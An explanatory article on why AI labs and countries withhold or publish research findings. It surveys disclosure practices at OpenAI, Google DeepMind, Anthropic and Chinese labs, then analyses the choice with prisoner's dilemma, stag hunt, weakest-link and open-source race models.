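# Unilateral restraint in publishing AI research under international competition

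## What it means to withhold AI research, and who does it

Publication restraint is an AI developer's choice to withhold a research finding, delay it, or publish it in less detail, because of what others could do with it. A finding here is a method, result or design insight that helps people build or use AI. Restraint is unilateral when one lab or country practises it with no assurance that others will do the same.

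Suppose a lab discovers how to train a model of a given ability at half the usual cost. Publishing the method would help universities, hospitals and start-ups, but also a hostile government and a competitor whose safety practices the lab distrusts. Five rivals are working on the same problem, and any of them may find the method within months. If the lab withholds it, the lab gives up the credit and some of the recruits and investors that credit attracts. If one of the five then publishes, the government and the competitor get the method anyway, only a few months later. The dispute over unilateral restraint is about whether such a delay is ever worth what the lab gives up, and what could lengthen it.

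### What a lab can hold back

Publication is rarely all or nothing. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues point out in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that a lab chooses what to release, to whom and when. Their advice to AI labs draws on practice in biology, computer security and nuclear technology.

The least a lab can reveal is that something works. Even that helps rivals, who then know the line of research can succeed. A lab reveals more by publishing the idea behind the result. In 2022 DeepMind researchers published the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, a rule for dividing a fixed computing budget between a larger model and more training data. Readers can apply the rule without any code, and Wasil and colleagues think the paper may have increased the number of groups able to build powerful language models. After the idea, a lab can share details such as the settings, the data mixture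 and the failed attempts, then the code, and finally the weights, which are the trained model's parameters. A model has open weights if anyone can download them.

A lab can release some parts of its work and withhold others. Weights can reveal a research finding, though they are not findings themselves. After the Chinese lab Moonshot AI released the weights and configuration of its model Kimi K3 in July 2026, *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) could describe the model's internal layout from the configuration alone. The model has 93 layers, 69 with one kind of attention mechanism and 24 with another. A lab can also restrict a model while leaving open what it will publish about the methods behind it. In November 2026 OpenAI limited its cybersecurity model to vetted users, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026). That limits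 access to the model but does not show whether OpenAI is withholding any research.

A lab can delay a paper, publish only part of it, or never publish it. Wasil and colleagues stress that publication, unlike withholding, can't be reversed. This gives an undecided lab a reason to wait, though waiting loses its value once a rival publishes.

### Three motives that look the same from outside

A lab may withhold a finding to prevent misuse, to keep its country ahead of another country, or to stay ahead of its competitors. Outsiders can't easily tell these motives apart, because in each case the paper never appears. Stated reasons help only a little, because a lab that wants to protect its products loses nothing by talking about safety, and many labs sincerely want both safety and protection for their products. Anthropic said in 2023 that it rarely publishes work on AI capabilities because it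 doesn't want to speed up AI progress, but the same policy also keeps its methods from competitors.

AI labs' motives are also mixed when they deal with outside reviewers. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, relays a report that Anthropic and OpenAI pressed for a say over what outside safety evaluators could publish about their models, because both feared for their trade secrets. OpenAI replied that it did not want to approve whole reports and usually removes only secret details. Anthropic said that reviewers it has worked with before decide for themselves what to publish.

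The motive for withholding research determines what is lost when a rival makes the same discovery. A company that keeps a method secret for profit earns money from every month of its head start, even if everyone catches up later, and it would keep the secret whether or not others kept theirs. A government that wants to stay ahead of one particular country loses only when that country gets the finding. A lab that fears misuse by anyone loses once the finding is public. Commercial secrecy is therefore the easiest kind to sustain alone, and its spread among the leading labs is poor evidence that they have learned to cooperate in withholding dangerous knowledge.

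### From open papers to embargoes

In the 2010s, AI researchers expected one another to publish. Whittlestone and Ovadya's *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* cites the backlash against *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a journal that planned to charge readers, and the push by leading conferences for open review and the release of code and data. Companies also published their research, as Google researchers did in 2017 with the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models.

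OpenAI broke with the custom in February 2019. It announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, but released only a small version, citing the danger that people would use the full model to produce deceptive text in bulk. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, after others had built comparable models. OpenAI had described its approach in a paper from the start but held back the full model's weights, the training data and the training code, so it was mostly withholding a model and only partly a finding.

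When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the research itself. Its technical report presented test results at length but left out the model's size and architecture, the hardware, the computing power, the data and the training method. OpenAI attributed the omissions to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models", without indicating how much each reason mattered.

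The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made its vetting of papers stricter, citing seven current and former research scientists there. According to the extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), the lab now held "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now," one researcher said. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* says the embargo lasted up to six months and adds that DeepMind blocked some papers outright, including comparisons unfavorable to Google's Gemini models.

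The scientists were anonymous and some had left DeepMind, perhaps unhappily, but the company did not deny the change. It said that it still shares a great deal of research and that the new policy resulted from its 2023 merger with Google Brain, Google's other AI lab. The scientists described a commercial motive. But in 2023 Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had also suggested to *TIME* that the industry might have to stop publishing openly, and told the magazine that powerful technologies need care.

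### What the leading labs publish now

The big American labs disclose little about how they build their main models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the developers that no longer disclose the parameter count, dataset size or training time of several of their most resource-intensive models. Of 95 notable models from 2025, 80 were released without training code and only four with open-source training code. In 2020 these two groups were about equal in size.

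*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 disclosures. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69, partly because Wan and colleagues tightened the criteria and added four companies, all of which scored below the average. Without those four, the average would be about 49. Still, Meta's score fell by 29 points, OpenAI's by 14, Google's by 6 and Anthropic's by 5. The index's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), lists Google and OpenAI among six companies that earned no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture.

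American labs, however, still publish research papers and long documents on the safety tests of new models. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared safety and reliability papers from five leading American companies and six universities up to March 2025. They found that the companies increasingly concentrated on questions that arise before a model reaches its users. Google also gives away the weights of smaller models, including Gemma 4, which a table in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) dates to April 2026.

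The leading Chinese labs release far more of their best work. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's report on its model series, came with downloadable weights for a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. It explains how the company made processing very long texts more efficient, gives equations for a change to the connections between layers, and names the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights during training). It reports training on 32 to 33 trillion tokens, or word fragments. It also describes how DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding, then taught a single model to imitate them all. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, was the largest open-weight model when it was released, and Alibaba published weights for its Qwen3.8 models in August 2026.

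Chinese openness has limits too, mostly around data and code. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked 41 releases against 24 criteria for disclosure about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The 27 releases with open weights but little else met five criteria on average, and none gave access to training code. DeepSeek's score was 6 for three releases, then fell to 5, 4 and 3. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found no full data recipe in any of 16 notable open releases. *K2-Horizon* (2026) shows that full disclosure is possible. It describes the release of six models with 380 intermediate checkpoints, 21.6 terabytes of training data, the training logs and the code for every step.

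These scores are an imperfect measure of restraint, because a company can disclose little about itself and still share its findings. Wan and colleagues gave DeepSeek 32 points, slightly below the average for the mid-table group that includes OpenAI, yet DeepSeek describes architectural ideas that OpenAI leaves out for its flagship models. The index also gives credit for disclosures about labour, energy, usage and policies, none of which would help a rival build a better model.

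### The claim that restraint is futile

Three terms from game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on one another, make the problem precise. A payoff is the value of an outcome to one actor, counting everything that actor cares about. An equilibrium is a set of choices, one per actor, where no actor would gain by being the only one to change. A collective action problem arises when a group would do better if all its members acted in some way, but each member individually has reason not to.

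Suppose six labs hold the same dangerous finding, and it stays secret only if all six withhold it. Lasting secrecy adds 3 to each lab's payoff, and withholding subtracts 1, so each lab gets 2 if all withhold and 0 if all publish. A lab that withholds while the other five publish gets −1. Universal publication is therefore an equilibrium, even though all six labs would prefer universal withholding. Universal withholding is also an equilibrium, but only while a lab would get less than 2 by publishing alone.

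The futility claim goes further than this. Its strongest version has five premises:

1. Rivals work on the same problems with similar people, hardware and background knowledge, so at least one of them will soon reach an equivalent of any finding that a lab withholds.
2. At least one of those who reach it will publish it, or release a model from which others can learn it.
3. From then on everyone can use the finding, including the people the first lab feared.
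4. In the meantime the first lab has lost credit, recruits and the corrections of outside readers.
5. Its silence has made no rival more likely to stay silent.

Therefore a lab or country that withholds alone pays the whole cost for a short delay, and would do better to publish.

The argument applies even to a lab that cares only about the public good. Let *b* be the world's benefit from each month of delay, *L* the expected delay in months, and *c* the harm done by withholding. Restraint is worthwhile when *b* × *L* is greater than *c*, and the claim is that *L* is too small. More rivals shorten the delay. If five rivals search independently, each with a constant chance of success and an average time of a year, the first succeeds after 12/5 = 2.4 months on average. More rivals also make it less likely that all of them keep the finding quiet. If each of the five independently had an 80% chance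 of doing so, the chance that all five would is 0.8⁵, about one in three. Wasil and colleagues make a similar point about dangerous systems, which 10% of developers may still build even if the other 90% are careful.

The gap between leading and following models gives the first premise some support. DeepSeek put itself roughly three to six months behind the best closed models, and Mozilla puts open models about four months behind closed ones. But these figures compare the abilities of finished models, so they do not measure how long a rival needs to rediscover a particular unpublished method. The followers may also owe part of their speed to papers that the leaders published.

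Current practice makes the second premise less certain than it would have been in 2017. If Google rediscovers what OpenAI has withheld, Google may well withhold it too, so the premise now depends on universities and labs such as DeepSeek publishing it. The conclusion also depends on *b*. Ten weeks would be worth little for a method that makes training slightly cheaper, but could be worth a great deal for a new way of breaking into software if the software's maintainers can fix it in eight.

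## Three games that describe the choice to withhold

Each rival that makes the same discovery as the first lab must also choose whether to publish it, and its decision may depend on what it expects the others to do. The claim that restraint is futile depends on the assumption that rivals will soon make the discovery and that one of them will publish it regardless of what the others do. Game theory can show when a lab's expectations would change its decision.

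Suppose two labs hold the same finding, and each must decide whether to withhold or publish it without knowing the other's decision. A lab's payoff is T (temptation) if it alone publishes, R (reward) if both withhold, P (punishment) if both publish, and S (sucker) if it alone withholds. The order of these payoffs matters more than their exact size, because it determines whether a lab would withhold if it knew its rival would withhold.

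### The prisoner's dilemma

The labs are in a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S. In the table below, T is 5, R is 3, P is 1 and S is 0. Each cell lists lab A's payoff first and lab B's second.

| | Lab B withholds | Lab B publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A withholds | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Lab A publishes | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B withholds, A gets 5 by publishing and 3 by withholding. If B publishes, A gets 1 by publishing and 0 by withholding. Publishing is better for A in both cases, and B's position is the same, so both publish and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had withheld. The 5 might represent the payoff to a lab that gets all the credit for a discovery, along with the recruits the credit attracts. The 0 might then represent the payoff to the rival that withheld, which gets no credit and still faces the danger from the published research.

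A lab in this position would publish even if it were certain that its rival would withhold, because its payoff would be 5 instead of 3. Promises and inspections are therefore not enough to stop it, and the payoffs themselves have to change. For example, a penalty of more than 2 for publishing would make withholding the better choice whatever the rival did.

Two papers from RAND, an American policy research organisation, describe the contest between the United States and China in this way. Both are about the race to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military work, and neither models the publication of research.

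*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that neglects safety. Reaching AGI first is worth *A*, and coming second is worth *B*. If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other has a lower probability, *x*, of being first. If either country accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger, which includes misuse, loss of control and war.

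Whether this is a prisoner's dilemma depends on what a country gains by accelerating alone. If both keep to the baseline, each can expect 0.5*A* + 0.5*B*. A country that accelerates alone can expect (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c*. The difference is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*, so the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*. If the rival is already accelerating, both countries incur *c* either way, so *c* drops out of the comparison and accelerating is always better.

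Suppose that *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is one quarter. Accelerating alone then raises a country's expected prize by 2, and the game changes when the shared loss rises above 2.

| A country's payoff | *c* = 1 | *c* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| It alone accelerates (T) | 7 | 5 |
| Both keep to the baseline (R) | 6 | 6 |
| Both accelerate (P) | 5 | 3 |
| It alone keeps to the baseline (S) | 3 | 1 |

When the cost is 1, each country accelerates whatever it expects the other to do. When the cost is 3, each accelerates only if it expects the other to. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the United States and China will both race as long as they agree that the prize outweighs the danger. If they came to agree that the danger outweighs the prize, both could hold back, but only if they had some way to check on each other.

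Root (2026) reaches a gloomier conclusion in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. In Root's model, two countries would grow fastest by cooperating, but in a single round each does best to sabotage the other. Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, and finds that each makes the conflict worse. Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, find that repetition can help. Root's two countries get a reason to cooperate, on stopping the spread of dangerous systems, only when the model includes risks that build up for both of them.

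These results apply only partly to publication. The comparison of a private gain with a shared cost still applies. But accelerating puts a country ahead of its rival, and publishing a finding gives it to the rival. A government that believed it was in a race for AGI might well speed up its research and keep the results secret. The temptation to publish comes from credit, recruits, customers and the improvements that outsiders make, none of which the RAND models include. Abraham and colleagues leave for later work the possibility that a country that comes second benefits from the leader's efforts, which is the normal case for published research because anyone can read the paper.

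### The stag hunt

The stag hunt takes its name from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag if they all take part, or each can catch a rabbit alone. A hunter who waits for the stag after the others have left goes hungry. The payoffs have the order R > T ≥ P > S, for example when R is 4, T is 3, P is 2 and S is 0.

| | Lab B withholds | Lab B publishes |
|---|---|---|
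| Lab A withholds | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Lab A publishes | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each lab now prefers to withhold if its rival withholds, and to publish if its rival publishes. Both outcomes are equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what each lab expects the other to do. Let *p* be the probability that lab A assigns to B withholding. A's expected payoff is 4*p* if it withholds and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, if it publishes. Withholding is better when 4*p* > 2 + *p*, which means *p* > 2/3. If A thinks B is only somewhat more likely than not to withhold, with *p* at 0.6 for example, A should still publish.

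More labs make the condition much harder to meet. Suppose that A has five rivals, that they decide independently, and that one publication would end the secrecy. The chance that all five withhold must then be above 2/3, so each must be about 92% likely to withhold, since 0.92⁵ is roughly 0.66. If each is only 90% likely to withhold, all five will do so just 59% of the time, and A should publish. If instead all five would follow the same leading lab, A needs to be only two-thirds sure that lab will withhold.

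The required confidence also depends on S, a lab's payoff when it alone withholds. In general, *p* must exceed (P − S)/((P − S) + (R − T)). If a public body compensated the lone withholder, raising S from 0 to 1, a lab would need to be only 50% sure that one rival would withhold, or 87% sure of each of five. Compensation would do less in a prisoner's dilemma, where a lab wants to publish even when its rival withholds.

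In *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, Babic and Wong (2026) argue that competition between the United States and China is closer to a stag hunt than to a race. One person's use of an AI model does not stop another from using it, and both countries would gain from trade and from avoiding dangerous mistakes. This shows that both could benefit from cooperation, but not that each would rather cooperate than take advantage of the other's cooperation, as R > T requires. The cooperation they have in mind also calls for more openness between the countries, so a government could follow their advice by publishing more.

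### How shared danger changes the game

A lab in a prisoner's dilemma would be in a stag hunt if T fell below R, that is, if publishing alone became worse for it than mutual silence. Fear of a shared disaster can have that effect. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that it already does in the race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Supporters of a US race assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman argue that, on the same assumptions, a race makes war between great powers, loss of control over the technology, and damage to liberal democracy more likely. They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt.

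Suppose a country that builds superintelligence alone gains *W* if it keeps control and loses *D* if it does not, and the chance of losing control is *q*. If nobody builds, its payoff is 0. Building alone is then worse than a mutual halt when *q* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *D*). That threshold is 10% for someone who thinks disaster would be nine times as bad as victory would be good, and 1% for someone who thinks it would be 99 times as bad.

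A stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma only if a country would prefer to build even when its rival does not. People who defend the race often stress how terrible it would be to come second, but that doesn't affect this preference, because a country can't lose to a rival that isn't building. It does mean that a country must be more confident of its rival's restraint before it stops building.

The same reasoning applies to a finding. Let *g* be what a lab gains by publishing alone instead of keeping mutual silence. Let *q* now be the chance that publication causes a disaster that silence would have prevented, and *h* the harm that disaster would do to the lab itself. Publishing alone is worse for the lab than mutual silence when *qh* is greater than *g*. So the lab will prefer mutual silence only if it believes that the disaster would hurt the lab itself and that silence would prevent it.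 A lab that expects a university to publish the method within weeks has little reason to think *q* is large.

A shared danger to the public is not enough to make a lab withhold research, because the lab may bear little of the harm. In a Time essay on whether AI is an arms race, the writer points out that most people may not care much whether Meta beats Microsoft, while researchers and investors seeking fame and money may care a great deal. If publishing would do the world 100 units of harm on average, of which the lab bears 1, and would bring the lab 2 units of benefit, the lab will publish. Two governments could therefore be in a stag hunt with each other while their labs are in a prisoner's dilemma.

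In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues work out how much harm states must fear from a catastrophe before they would halt work on superintelligence out of self-interest. Each of two states either pauses or races. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. They express the harm of a catastrophe as a multiple of the value of a safe victory. They also vary the size of one state's lead, the winner's advantage, and the uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence.

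Roussel and colleagues' formulas give two thresholds when two states are equally strong, the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low. If catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a stag hunt. Above 8.9, each pauses even if it expects the other to race. The researchers call the stag hunt the world of Trust and the last case Safe Harmony. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a state that is less sure what its sprint will achieve has less reason to take the risk.

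Publication has no obvious counterpart to Safe Harmony. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a state that pauses may still win, and would then win safely, so its caution reduces the danger even when its rival races. A lab that stays silent after its rival has published the same finding barely reduces the danger. The RAND model of Abraham and colleagues, in which both countries suffer the full harm as soon as either accelerates, is closer to this case. Fear can make a lab willing to withhold alongside others, but gives it little reason to withhold alone when a rival is about to publish.

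Roussel and colleagues also argue that the fear is growing. They cite the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause in training the largest models, which more than 30,000 people signed, and the declaration on AI risk by 28 countries at Bletchley Park later that year. They concede that racing still dominates, but argue that a moratorium in states' own interest may be closer than most people assume. Letters and declarations are poor evidence for this. They show that people are worried, but the thresholds depend on how much advantage over a rival a government would give up for safety.

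### The weakest link

So far a lab has had only two options, to publish or to withhold. But a finding that a lab withholds can still leak through a stolen file, a talkative employee or a paper that reveals more than its writers intended. Each lab also chooses how hard to work at preventing leaks, and the finding stays secret only as long as the least careful lab that holds it can keep it secret.

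In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) studied goods that benefit a whole community once they exist. Economists had usually assumed that the amount of such a good is the sum of everyone's contributions. Under Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule, the amount is the smallest contribution, as with a chain in which each person looks after one link. Under the best-shot rule, it is the largest, as when a community needs only one person to win a prize. Secrecy follows the weakest-link rule. If five labs can each keep a finding secret for five years but a sixth can do so for only three months, the finding stays secret for three months. For people who want the finding to be public, the best-shot rule applies, because only one lab needs to publish it.

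Hirshleifer's result seems at first to favor secrecy. Communities provide too little of most public goods because each member hopes that others will do the work. Hirshleifer showed that this problem is considerably milder under the weakest-link rule and worse under the best-shot rule. Under the weakest-link rule, a lab can't leave the work to others, because its own lapse ruins the result. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the prediction with participants who moved one after another and found strong confirmation.

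Players who move at the same time have a harder task, because they must guess what everyone else will do. *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reported experiments on this problem, and *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) describes them in detail. Students at Texas A&M University each chose an effort from 1 to 7 without communicating. Each student earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times his or her own effort. The table shows the earnings for three of the seven levels.

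| Own effort | Lowest in group: 7 | Lowest in group: 4 | Lowest in group: 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $1.30 | $0.70 | $0.10 |
| 4 | – | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| 1 | – | – | $0.70 |

Everyone does best if all choose 7, but any common level is an equilibrium because a student who goes above the others wastes effort and one who goes below lowers the minimum. After each round, the students learned the lowest effort in their group.

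In groups of 14 to 16, students' first choices varied widely, but effort then fell quickly. Within ten rounds, 72% of the students had reached an effort of 1. The experimenters then made effort free, and by the fifth round 96% chose 7. When effort cost 10 cents a unit again, 84% were back at 1 within five rounds. The students evidently understood the game, but their recent experience of near-universal high effort did not prevent the decline. Pairs did far better with the same payoffs. When the same two students stayed together, 90% reached an effort of 7 within seven rounds, but choices showed no clear trend when partners changed every round.

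Group size mattered so much because a student who chose 7 needed everyone else to choose it too. If a student is choosing only between 7 and 1, and expects the others to be doing the same, 7 is the better choice when the chance that everyone else chooses 7 is above one half. With one partner, that partner must be more than 50% likely to choose 7. With 15 others, each must be more than 95% likely to. Crawford adds that the best outcome is fragile in a large group, since a single student who switches to low effort makes low effort the better choice for everybody.

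Six AI labs would form a larger group than the pairs of students but a smaller one than a group of 14, so the experiments do not settle how the labs would behave. Some conditions make the labs' task easier, since they can talk, sign agreements and deal with the same rivals for years, much as the fixed pairs kept the same partners. But the students learned the group's lowest effort after each round, whereas a lab may never hear of a theft from a competitor, which makes its task harder. The students could also start again with a new round, while labs cannot withdraw a finding once it is public.

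Secrecy is also harder to sustain when the labs know that one of them is careless. If a rival will leak a finding within months, a lab gains nothing by paying to guard it for longer. Its best response is to cut spending until its own secrecy would last about as long as the rival's. Helping the lab with the weakest security may therefore protect the finding more than further precautions at the lab with the strongest.

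### How long the others take to publish

In the stag hunt and weakest-link games, a secret is either kept or lost. But withholding a result often only delays its publication until someone else publishes it, and a simple model shows how long the delay is.

Suppose that *n* labs are looking for the same result, and that each finds it independently at a constant rate *r*, the expected number of discoveries per year. If *k* labs withhold whatever they find, *n* − *k* labs remain that would publish at once. Their rates add up to (*n* − *k*)*r*, so the chance that none has published after *t* years is e^(−(*n* − *k*)*rt*). The average wait for publication is the inverse of the combined rate:

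average wait = 1/((*n* − *k*)*r*) years.

The example has six labs, each with a rate of 0.5 per year, so a lab working alone would take two years on average. The table gives the average time from the start of the search to publication.

| Labs that withhold (*k*) | Labs that would publish | Average wait in months | Months gained from the last lab to join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | – |
| 1 | 5 | 4.8 | 0.8 |
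| 2 | 4 | 6 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 24 | 12 |

In the model, one lab that withholds alone causes a delay of 0.8 months, and each further lab that withholds adds more than the one before. If all six withheld, the delay would never end. Real secrets would not last forever, because there are also universities, new companies and leaks, which the model leaves out.

A lab that adopts a policy of silence before anyone has made the discovery can expect to delay publication by 0.8 months. In five cases out of six, another lab finds the result first and publishes it, so the policy achieves nothing. In the sixth, the lab itself is first and its silence delays publication by 4.8 months on average, and one sixth of 4.8 is 0.8. For a lab that already has an unpublished finding, the relevant figure is 4.8 months. The futility claim therefore looks weaker when applied to a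 particular finding than to a general policy.

The delay also varies widely around the average. With five labs that would publish, there is a 19% chance that at least one will publish within a month, and an 8% chance that none will have published after a year. A lab that withholds to give software maintainers ten weeks for a repair can't count on them having that long.

Each additional lab that withholds adds more delay than the one before, so withholding can become worthwhile for a lab once enough others do it. Suppose a lab would withhold only if doing so added more than three months of delay. It would not withhold alone, which adds 0.8 months, or as the third lab, which adds 2, but it would as the fourth, which adds 4. Labs with these payoffs are in a stag hunt with several players. If the labs placed no value on delay, they would gain nothing from withholding, so they would prefer universal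 publication to universal silence and face no dilemma.

### Which game a real case resembles

Telling a prisoner's dilemma from a stag hunt requires knowing whether a lab would still publish if it were sure its rivals would withhold. It would in a prisoner's dilemma but not in a stag hunt. We can't distinguish the games by what labs do after a rival has published, because publishing is then the better choice in both. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model after others had built comparable ones, which it would have had reason to do in either game. Public statements are not much better as evidence, because a lab in a prisoner's dilemma also wants its rivals to withhold and so has reason to call for general restraint.

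The content of a finding suggests which game best describes the choice to withhold it. If a method makes training slightly cheaper, the lab that publishes it gets the credit while any harm is spread across the world, so the prisoner's dilemma is more likely to fit. A technique for breaking the safeguards of every leading model would hurt the lab that published it as well as its rivals, so a stag hunt is more plausible. The weakest-link game fits when several labs already have the finding and all want to keep it secret, so the main threat is carelessness or theft.

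Some cases fit none of the three games. When a lab withholds research for commercial reasons, as researchers at Google DeepMind said it did with its embargo, the lab benefits whatever its rivals do, so it faces no dilemma and doesn't need to trust them.

All three games treat the players as equals, which AI labs are not. Roussel and colleagues find conditions under which a leading state pauses and a weaker one races, and a lab that is behind may likewise gain more from publishing than the leader does. In their basic form, the games also allow each lab only one decision. A real lab can withhold a finding today and publish it next month, but it can't withhold a finding it has already published. It can also decide whether to withhold based on what rivals did last time.

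The games also assume that each lab knows its situation. In the two-lab tables, both labs have the finding and each knows the other has it. In reality, a lab withholding a result looks the same from outside as a lab that has found nothing. Two labs could keep the same method secret for a year, each unaware that the other had it. Either might then publish for fear that someone else was about to, even though the other lab was still withholding it.

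## Why labs that are behind choose to publish

A lab that trails its rivals can gain more from publishing than the leader can, and lose less. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) uses this idea to model a race in which labs or countries decide whether to open-source an AI model. The same comparison of gains and losses applies to publishing a research finding.

### A race measured by the gap

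Each lab in the race has a position, which is a number representing its scientific progress. If nobody publishes, a lab reaches position *d* through its own work. A lab that publishes adds δ to its own position, because outsiders fix bugs and suggest improvements, and a better reputation helps it recruit. It also adds Δ to the position of each rival, which can study the work and build on it. Δ can differ between rivals. A lab's payoff is its own position minus that of its best competitor.

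Suppose that every lab is withholding and lab *i* considers publishing. Its own position would rise by δ*ᵢ*, and each rival *j* would rise from *dⱼ* to *dⱼ* + Δ*ᵢⱼ*. Lab *i* gains by publishing when

δ*ᵢ* > max(*dⱼ* + Δ*ᵢⱼ*) − max(*dⱼ*),

where each maximum is taken over its rivals. The right-hand side is the rise in the position of the best competitor, which may be a different lab after the publication.

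In a hypothetical example, the leading lab is at 100 and a follower is at 80. If the follower publishes, it gains 5 and the leader gains 2, so the gap narrows from 20 to 17. If the leader publishes, it gains 3 and the follower gains 6, so the gap also narrows to 17.

| | Follower withholds | Follower publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Leader withholds | 20 | 17 |
| Leader publishes | 17 | 14 |

The leader wants the gap between them to be as large as possible, and the follower wants it to be as small as possible. Whatever the other does, the leader does better by withholding and the follower does better by publishing. In the only equilibrium, therefore, the leader withholds, the follower publishes, and the gap is 17.

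With two labs, whatever one gains the other loses, so no outcome is better for both than another. This makes the game different from the three in the previous section. If both labs agreed not to publish, the gap would return to 20 and the follower would be 3 worse off, so it would have no reason to agree unless the leader offered something in return.

### Where rank comes in

Mladenovic and colleagues conclude that lower-ranked labs have an incentive to publish when no other lab does. With only two labs, however, the starting positions cancel out of the condition, which becomes δ > Δ. The follower in the example would therefore publish even if the leader stood at 81 or the follower were ahead. The result depends on the assumption that a trailing lab's work helps the leader little, while a leader's work helps the others a lot.

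It is reasonable to assume that Δ does not exceed δ, because a leader has often already found what a follower is about to publish and so learns nothing from the paper. But a method that halves the cost of training may be worth most to the lab with the most chips, even if a poorer lab invented it. In that case Δ could exceed δ, and the follower should keep the method to itself.

With three labs, rank itself matters. Suppose the labs stand at 100, 80 and 60, and the last one can publish a method that would add 5 to its own position, 2 to the leader's and 10 to the middle lab's. Publishing would cut its distance from the leader from 40 to 37, so it publishes. It doesn't care that the middle lab gains twice as much as it does, because the leader is still its strongest competitor. But the leader's margin over the middle lab drops from 20 to 12. A leader can therefore lose much of its advantage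 to a release that barely helps the lab that published it.

A leader can also have reason to publish a little. Mladenovic and colleagues extend the model to partial openness, such as releasing weights without data or code. Suppose three labs stand at 100, 80 and 75, and a full release by the leader would add 4 to its own position, 2 to the second lab's and 12 to the third's. A half release would add half as much to each. That would put the leader at 102 and the other two at 81, so its margin would rise from 20 to 21. A full release would put the leader at 104 and the third lab at 87, cutting the margin to 17. With only two labs, partial openness is never better than both full release and no release.

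### What the model leaves out

The model does not include misuse. Mladenovic and colleagues measure social welfare as the total progress of all labs, so a release that helps several of them counts as a benefit even if it also helps criminals. Adding a shared harm would not change the labs' choices, because a disaster that set every lab back by the same amount would leave each lab's position relative to its best competitor unchanged. Fear of such a disaster encourages restraint only if labs care how well they do, and not just whether they are ahead.

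The model is also an odd fit for a race that its designers describe as winner-takes-all. Narrowing the gap by 3 is worth the same to a lab that is 20 behind as to one that is 2 behind and would overtake the leader. The model leaves out any prize for finishing first and any income for a company that comes third but has many customers. It assumes that each lab decides once and knows exactly what everyone would gain. Mladenovic and colleagues leave uncertainty about those gains to later work, although a lab can rarely predict what a rival will do with its paper.

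### Why Chinese labs gave their work away

The strategic case for openness fits Chinese labs well. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release powerful models openly, from start-ups such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI to large companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. It reports that researchers at these labs see open releases as a way to gain credibility in the global AI community, and that many argue a large community of outside developers keeps innovation going. These are the benefits that δ stands for.

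Recruitment also gives labs a reason to publish findings as well as weights. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company lost nothing by publishing papers, and that technical staff find it rewarding when others follow their work. He also argued that secrecy would give only temporary protection against a disruptive technology, and that the company's real advantage was its team. A founder who is hiring has reason to say this, but DeepSeek's detailed papers are consistent with his account.

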